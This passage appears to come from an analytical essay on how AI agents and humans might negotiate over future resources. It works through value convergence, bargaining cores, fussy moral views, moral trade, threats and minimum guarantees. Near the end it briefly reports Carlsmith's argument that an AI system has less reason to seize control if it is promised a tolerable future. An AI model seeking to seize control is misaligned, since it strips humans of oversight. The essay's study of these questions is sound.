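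Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a form of selection in which patient agents come to own most resources because they save more. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends enough to reduce its growth to 3%. The patient agent owns about 87% of their combined wealth after 100 years and 98% after 200. Altruists might save more than others because they want to help people in the distant future, so this kind of selection could favor altruism. But it would equally favor someone who wanted to own as many galaxies as possible. And if agents divide up the future early, saving won't have time to change who controls it.

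If competition did lead to the same values everywhere, those values would be the ones that helped their holders survive and expand. Cooperation might be among them, but the argument gives no reason to expect art, leisure or wild habitats to survive if they use more resources than they contribute. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that society could fail to reach a very good future even if nearly everybody held the same moral view, because evolutionary forces rather than deliberate choices might shape the outcome.

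### AI systems built alike

AI systems might also agree because they started out similar. Developers use similar methods and much of the same training text, and one company can run millions of copies of a single model. If most of the agents in a negotiation came from a few models, they might already share many values and ideas about fairness.

Similarity could help AI systems negotiate even where their goals differ. Two copies of the same model would be more likely to favor the same bargaining rule. They might also predict each other more accurately, and so be less likely to commit to incompatible demands.

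The main objection is that the people and organisations using these systems have different interests. A company and its supplier might both start with the same model, but each would want its version to bargain hard for it. Further training or instructions could give the two versions different goals and change what each treats as a fair division or a credible threat. The negotiation would then resemble one between two people with AI assistants. That might be safer than bargaining with an AI system that had alien goals, since people seem less likely to carry out extreme threats. But whose interests prevailed could still depend on order, power and luck.

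Even without this tuning, two training runs that use the same design could produce systems with different goals, because training involves chance. Copies of a single finished model avoid this problem, but they can still diverge as they accumulate different experiences. Different groups of copies can also settle on opposite opinions, as happened in the conformity experiments.

If the similarity survived all this, choosing different agents from the same family of models would make little difference to the outcome. Some path dependence could remain, because which family became dominant could depend on which developer moved first. Copies of a model would also share any flaw in its values, so their agreement wouldn't show that those values were good.

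## Whether many different outcomes would be acceptable

If nothing draws AI systems towards the same values, the order of negotiation, power and luck could decide which mixture of values they end up with. This would matter much less if nearly all mixtures were acceptable. But a mixture can be acceptable to the agents that negotiated it without being good by any outside moral standard. For example, an agent focused on research and another focused on cheap goods might both gain from agreeing to drain every marsh in the region, even though this would kill the frogs living there.

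### What the agents themselves could accept

An agent has no reason to accept less than its disagreement point. In a larger group, several agents can also leave together, so economists use a stricter test called the core. A deal is in the core if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving and acting on its own.

Suppose again that the research, habitat and cheap-goods agents are dividing a fund, here of size 1. An agent alone can secure nothing, but any two can secure an amount v without the third. A deal in the core must then give every pair at least v, so no agent can get more than 1 − v.

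| What any pair can secure | Most that one agent can get in the core | Is 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 in the core? | Is 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 in the core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | No deal passes | No | No |

When the fund needs all three agents, every division is in the core, including the equal one they reach by bargaining together and the unequal one they reach if two of them merge first. If any pair can secure 0.6, the unequal division is no longer in the core, because the two agents with a quarter each would gain by leaving together. If any pair can secure 0.8, no division is in the core, because some pair would always gain by leaving.

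The agents may also care whether the procedure was fair. An agent could reasonably accept a random order of mergers in advance and still dislike ending up with a quarter of the fund.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a test of acceptability that covers more than the AI systems doing the negotiating. AI systems would follow standards suited to their social roles, and everyone with a stake in those standards would negotiate and agree on them. Somebody would still have to decide who has a stake and who speaks for those who can't speak for themselves.

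### Beings that can't refuse a deal

Tests based on what the parties would accept do little to protect anyone without bargaining power. If humans have lost all their influence and the three agents can secure the whole fund without them, any division that gives humans a share falls outside the core, because the agents could do better by leaving them out. Comparing the deal with a fallback doesn't help much either, because if a caged chicken's fallback is its present cage, a slightly larger cage passes the test.

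Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups that protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Developers could also design digital minds that never complain about their work and even enjoy it. The arrangement might still be wrong, so these minds' consent would be poor evidence that a deal was good.

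An agent with bargaining power may still care about those without it. If most agents were indifferent to the welfare of digital minds but could improve it with little loss to their own goals, a minority that cared could offer them concessions to do so. But this protection depends on which agents take part. The habitat agent might make concessions to save a marsh without caring whether the animals there suffer.

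Giving every being a vote would not be neutral, because digital minds could soon multiply until they are the majority. On moral views that see something distinctively important in human values, their majority could mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

### What a smaller share costs

In the fund example, merging early reduced an agent's share from 1/3 to 1/4. If the agent's utility is proportional to its share, it loses a quarter of the utility it would have had, but if a tenth of the resources is enough to give it everything it wants, it loses nothing. The same order effect can therefore be serious for one agent and irrelevant to another.

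Economic growth could make more agents resemble the second kind. Drexler (2024) argues in *Paretotopian goal alignment* that the prospect of far greater resources can reduce greed and conflict, even if dividing them is a zero-sum game. Suppose each of the three agents has 1 unit now and the total is about to grow from 3 units to 3,000. A third of the new total is 1,000 units and a quarter is 750. If an agent's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, its utility rises from 0 to 3 with the larger share and to about 2.88 with the smaller one, so taking the smaller share reduces its gain by only about 4%.

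Such an agent also has little reason to fight for more. If a failed attempt to seize the extra 250 units would leave it with only 1 unit, the attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below about 4%. For an agent whose utility is proportional to its resources, the limit would be about 25%. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that trying to grab more invites opposition, which strengthens the case for settling on shares that others see as reasonably fair.

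*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* concedes that bargaining doesn't make shares fair, since those who start with more typically gain more from trade. It suggests that this may be acceptable if everyone's resources grow by many orders of magnitude. But if resources grow in proportion to what each party already holds, a party that starts with nothing gains nothing.

The timing of the negotiation also matters. Many people want a comfortable life most, and also have weaker wishes that have no limit. If they bargained now, a modest share might give them most of what they want. Forethought notes that once they are very rich, only the unlimited wishes are left to satisfy, and these are much harder to satisfy.

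### Fussy and easygoing views

How much a moral view would lose under a different mixture depends on how many futures it counts as good. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, which means that getting it for certain would be better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

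They then consider all the ways the future could go if humanity survives and people try no more seriously than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if it counts very few of these futures as mostly great, say less than 1% of them, weighted by probability. The more of them it counts as mostly great, the more easygoing it is.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible views are fussy, partly because one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. They consider a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion happy, free people live on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. These people might still mistreat digital minds, or have far fewer descendants than they could. They might be blissful but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those goods matter in themselves. These flaws might not be obvious to the people living there.

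A simple model treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If five factors are all at 0.9, the value is 0.59. If one of them falls to 0.1, the value drops to 0.07. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the expected product is about 0.03. These results depend on multiplying the factors. If they were averaged instead, the future with one serious flaw would still score 0.74.

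Their more systematic argument sorts moral views by how value grows with resources.

| Type of view | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value is proportional to resources | Nearly all available resources, used in almost the best way |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | The same, in practice |
| The value humanity adds has a low upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Almost no bads anywhere |
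| The value humanity adds has a low upper limit, and bads are subtracted from goods first | A moderate surplus of goods over bads |

On the linear view in the first row, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies. The resources must also go to the right things, because the best uses are probably far better than most others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about what advanced technology could produce, but they also argue that uncertainty about how much better the best uses are is enough to support the same conclusion.

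An upper limit on the value of the whole universe changes little. The universe is probably vast and contains other civilisations, so humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total value. Over such a small range, value rises in almost a straight line, even if it levels off overall.

The views in the last two rows apply the limit to the value that humanity itself adds. Suppose n star systems full of good lives are worth n/(n + 1), so one system is worth half the maximum. Suppose also that humanity settles 10²² systems and one of them contains only suffering. If bads count separately on the same scale, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5, for a total of about 0.5. A second bad system would lower the total to about 0.33. One or two bad systems in 10²² are therefore enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

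If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the formula, the total stays very close to 1. This is the one easygoing view in the table, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering cancel a much larger number of flourishing ones, leaving a value of 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single star system of good lives would then raise the value to mostly great. If the view also puts no limit on how bad things can get, a small risk of a terrible future could make extinction preferable.

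### Value fragility

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions when agents optimise for them intensely. Suppose one agent wants as many species as possible in the region and another wants as many animals as possible. With limited means, both would protect the marshes. But with complete control and advanced technology, the first might keep a few specimens of every species in tiny enclosures, while the second might fill the region with whichever insect takes up the least space. Each agent would see the other's result as nearly worthless.

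Carlsmith separates value fragility from the question of whether different people would reach the same values by careful reflection. If value were fragile and small differences between people survived reflection, we should expect to find most other people's ideal futures nearly worthless. Carlsmith doubts that such differences would survive, at least between small variations on a single person, and would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great. Carlsmith offers these views as guesses and would like to see more rigorous work on when fragility holds.

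Some values are clearly not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would find almost any future acceptable. An agent that mainly wants to prevent suffering would too, as long as the other agents have no reason to cause it. An agent can also care somewhat about how well things go by another agent's standards, which would lead it to leave room for what that agent values.

Value could also be fragile in a world of many agents. If the agents' goals are paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, a balance of power between them does not benefit someone who values none of these. Carlsmith has not found a strong explanation of why such a balance would help, though many people feel that it would.

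To somebody outside the bargain who values neither paperclips nor thumbtacks, a 60–40 mixture of the two is no better or worse than a 40–60 one, so it hardly matters if the order of negotiations decides between them. The order matters more to that person if it affects whether anything they value gets into the mixture at all. If something does, and they value it in proportion to its share, a fall in that share from 1/3 to 1/4 loses a quarter of the value.

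### The case that many futures would be good enough

The strongest argument for an easygoing view starts with the choices that fussy views recommend. A linear view would prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Most people would find that choice appalling. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it seems fanatical and that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. We could take the oddness of the choice as evidence against linear views.

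Half the best feasible value is also a strange standard for "good enough". In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future as barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the achievable value. Our own world might be such a future even without its harms, and the common-sense utopia would be vastly better than that. The joy and freedom of people in that utopia would be just as real if something far greater had been possible.

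Another objection is that the argument applies only to views that can rank every pair of prospects and that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes that rational agents must follow those axioms and argues that some values may be impossible to compare. Someone might think that a society devoted to knowledge and one devoted to natural beauty are both excellent, but that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. That person cannot be placed on the scale from 0 to 1, and could find many mixtures acceptable without being easygoing in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense.

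Moral uncertainty doesn't settle whether many different outcomes would be acceptable. Forethought considers someone who divides their confidence equally among three moral views. One unbounded view values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, and two bounded views each value it at 0.8. The simple average is 0.53, just above the threshold for a mostly great future. But averaging this way assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give the unbounded view more influence, which again leads to the fussy conclusion that few futures are mostly great.

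These objections reasonably support the view that many futures would be wonderful compared with today. They are weaker against the claim that those futures could differ enormously in value, because someone who would be content with any of them could still have strong reasons to prefer one.

### How trade makes a mixture good by several standards

An outcome can satisfy a fussy view that not everybody shares if the view's supporters can trade. *Convergence and Compromise* describes moral trade, an exchange in which people try to make the world better by their own standards. For example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, take the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything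 they want. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a similar example, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians settle distant galaxies.

Groups can also share the same resources if they find a hybrid good, something that scores highly on several views at once. Some people might value only bliss and others only wisdom, and both could be happy with a society of wise and blissful beings. Suppose n groups with linear views have equal resources. If each group spends its share separately, it achieves 1/n of its maximum. If they instead put everything into a hybrid that achieves a fraction h of the maximum on every view, they all do better when h is more than 1/n.

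Hybrid goods could also make the order of mergers irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose one kind of project scores 0.9 on each of the three agents' goals, while a project devoted to a single goal scores 1 on that goal and 0 on the others. With weights of 1/3 each, a merged agent would put everything into the hybrid, which scores 0.9 against 1/3 for any single-goal project. If the order of mergers instead led to weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the merged agent would make the same choice, since the best single-goal project would score only 1/2.

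Such hybrids may be rare when linear views have very specific requirements. Forethought warns that similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. For example, two people who want different gods worshipped may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Even a perfect hybrid can at most double what each of two equal parties achieves, because each already has half the resources.

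### Paying for goods that everybody values a little

Large groups may gain more by funding something they all care about slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls something a moral public good if many people value its existence for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Suppose each of N people has the utility function

uᵢ = xᵢ + m × y

where xᵢ is spending on person i's private goal, y is total spending on the shared good, and m is how much a unit of the shared good is worth compared with a unit of the private one. If everybody moves one unit from private goals to the shared good, each person loses 1 and gains mN. The deal benefits them all if mN is more than 1, and they break even at N = 1/m. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* states the condition for funding as N ≥ 1/m.

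Suppose a million people each own a galaxy and value the shared good a thousandth as much as copies of themselves. Acting alone, each person would spend everything on copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a thousand times as much value. With only three agents, the shared good would have to be worth at least a third as much as each agent's own goal. Adding copies of the habitat agent wouldn't help if they all wanted more habitat in total, because spending on habitat would already benefit all of them. So N has to be the number of distinct private goals rather than the number of programs.

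Each person would do better still by keeping their galaxy while the others contribute. A contract that requires everybody to sign fails if one person refuses. If it requires only 90% to sign, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. People might even change their values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody asks them to contribute. Forethought therefore thinks government taxation is currently the best approach, even though it makes some people pay for goods they don't value.

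The formula also assumes that people respond to how much their spending achieves. If they always gave a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods, coordination wouldn't increase that fraction. A group might also agree on a shared good that is worthless or harmful by other standards, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

### How many powerholders would be best

*The value of moral diversity* also models how the future's value depends on the number of powerholders, the people who together decide what happens to it. Forethought assumes that the correct moral view is linear and divides powerholders into three types. Committed altruists, whom it calls bodhisattvas, devote their resources to that view. Rivals have unlimited wishes that are incompatible with it. Everybody else is satisfied with resources near home, so the altruists and rivals divide the distant galaxies. With B altruists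 and R rivals who are equally rich on average, the fraction of possible value achieved is

B/(B + R)

If each powerholder has a chance p of being an altruist and q of being a rival, the expected fraction for N powerholders is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The term in square brackets is the chance that the group contains at least one altruist or rival. Adding people raises this chance toward 1, and the expected fraction levels off at p/(p + q).

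A larger group is also more likely to include a destroyer, someone who would ruin everything if they could. The table shows the effect of adding destroyers at a rate of 1 in a million to a population where altruists and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, the rate in one of Forethought's examples.

| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
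| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Forethought has only rough estimates of these rates, from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million for altruists and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million for destroyers. Allowing for this range, it finds that adding powerholders helps up to about 10⁵ or 10⁶ if there are no destroyers, but only up to about 10⁴ if there are. It thinks a single destroyer probably couldn't ruin everything, so it gives that risk less weight. Shared moral goods are a reason to have more powerholders, up to about a million. Powerholders may also reflect better if equals challenge them, but most of that benefit comes with the first 10 to 100 people.

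Taking these models together, Forethought estimates that 10⁴ to 10⁶ powerholders would be best, but says that this range depends heavily on guesses and that the true optimum is probably higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. They also assume that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen living humans do, but a small group that took power together would probably be much more alike.

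That last assumption matters even more for AI systems. A million copies of one model might add little more diversity than a single copy, and so barely raise the chance of including an altruist. The number of distinct value systems with real power is therefore a better guide than the number of agents. On this view, path dependence would do the most harm if early events excluded the only altruist from a small group, because the formula's expected value would then fall to zero, whereas losing one altruist from a very large group would change almost nothing.

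### What executed threats could destroy

Trade would do much less good if agents also threatened one another and some of the threats went ahead, as can happen when two sides commit themselves before either sees what the other has done. Suppose a fraction t of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does as much harm as k units spent well would do good. If all other resources go to good uses, the value of the future is

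1 − t − kt

| Share of resources spent on executed threats | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.10 | −9.10 |

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. At the top of that range, devoting 1% of resources to threats would lose 11% of the possible value. The loss would be greater if some harms also took fewer resources to produce than the goods that could offset them. On a view that counts bads separately from goods, almost any executed threat could rule out a mostly great future.

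*Convergence and Compromise* compares several moral views on the assumption that executed threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources. Forethought finds a mostly great future likely only on bounded views that subtract bads from goods before applying the bound and don't give bads much extra weight. If agents could prevent such threats, trade and compromise would fall short of a mostly great future only on linear views. It might therefore be worth sacrificing a lot to prevent threats.

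Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Those with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion. A legal system might stop this, but Forethought isn't sure that all sides would agree to one or that it would last. It also notes that researchers publish little about threats, for fear of encouraging them, so there are few public estimates of how often people would carry them out.

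MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will achieve about 5 to 10% of its possible value. Forethought attributes much of the hope in this estimate to trade between groups that include some people with accurate moral views. Threats, linear preferences and concentrated power are among the main reasons the estimate isn't higher. It is a personal judgment and excludes the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

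### Minimum guarantees and room for revision

Some moral views could be satisfied with so few resources that almost everything would be left for the others. If a hundred views each needed 0.01% of all resources, guaranteeing every one of them that share would use only 1% of the total. Path dependence would then no longer affect whether those views were satisfied, because each would get the share it needed whatever the order of negotiations.

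A guarantee also helps linear agents, but less. Suppose each of the three agents is guaranteed a tenth of the fund, and they bargain over the remaining 0.7. If research and habitat merge first, each gets 0.1 + 0.7/4, or 0.275, instead of 0.25. The loss from merging early falls from 0.083 to 0.058. An agent satisfied with a tenth can't lose anything it values in the negotiations, because the guarantee already covers it.

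Animals and people without power would have to get the guarantee from agents that don't need their consent. An agent that isn't sure it will stay powerful has a selfish reason to support such a guarantee. A guarantee can also make conflict less likely. Carlsmith argues that an AI system has less reason to seize control if humans credibly promise it a tolerable future without a takeover. But no AI system expects to become an animal, so animals would still depend on somebody's concern for them. They would also need a guarantee about how others treat them, since they can't spend a share of a fund.

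A guarantee can't protect anyone against a moral mistake that all the negotiators share. To allow for such mistakes, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia" instead of a particular ideal future. Viatopia is a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures are still possible. In the discussion thread, a reader similarly suggested making society better at finding improvements instead of steering it towards one narrow target. Moorhouse hoped that much the same actions, such as preventing concentrations of power, would serve both aims.

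Suppose the three agents commit a tenth of their resources now and keep the rest until they have learned more. On a linear view, a worthless first use would lose at most a tenth of the possible value. On a view that counts bad things separately from good ones, the committed tenth could contain enough suffering to spoil the whole future, so the agents would need to rule out serious harms from the start.

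Keeping decisions open also lets whoever is strongest at each review demand better terms. The agents could reduce this problem by making the minimum guarantees and the ban on threats binding, and allowing revisions only to how the remaining resources are used. They would still have to agree on who could change the rules and how, and that first agreement could depend on who was present and how much power each had.
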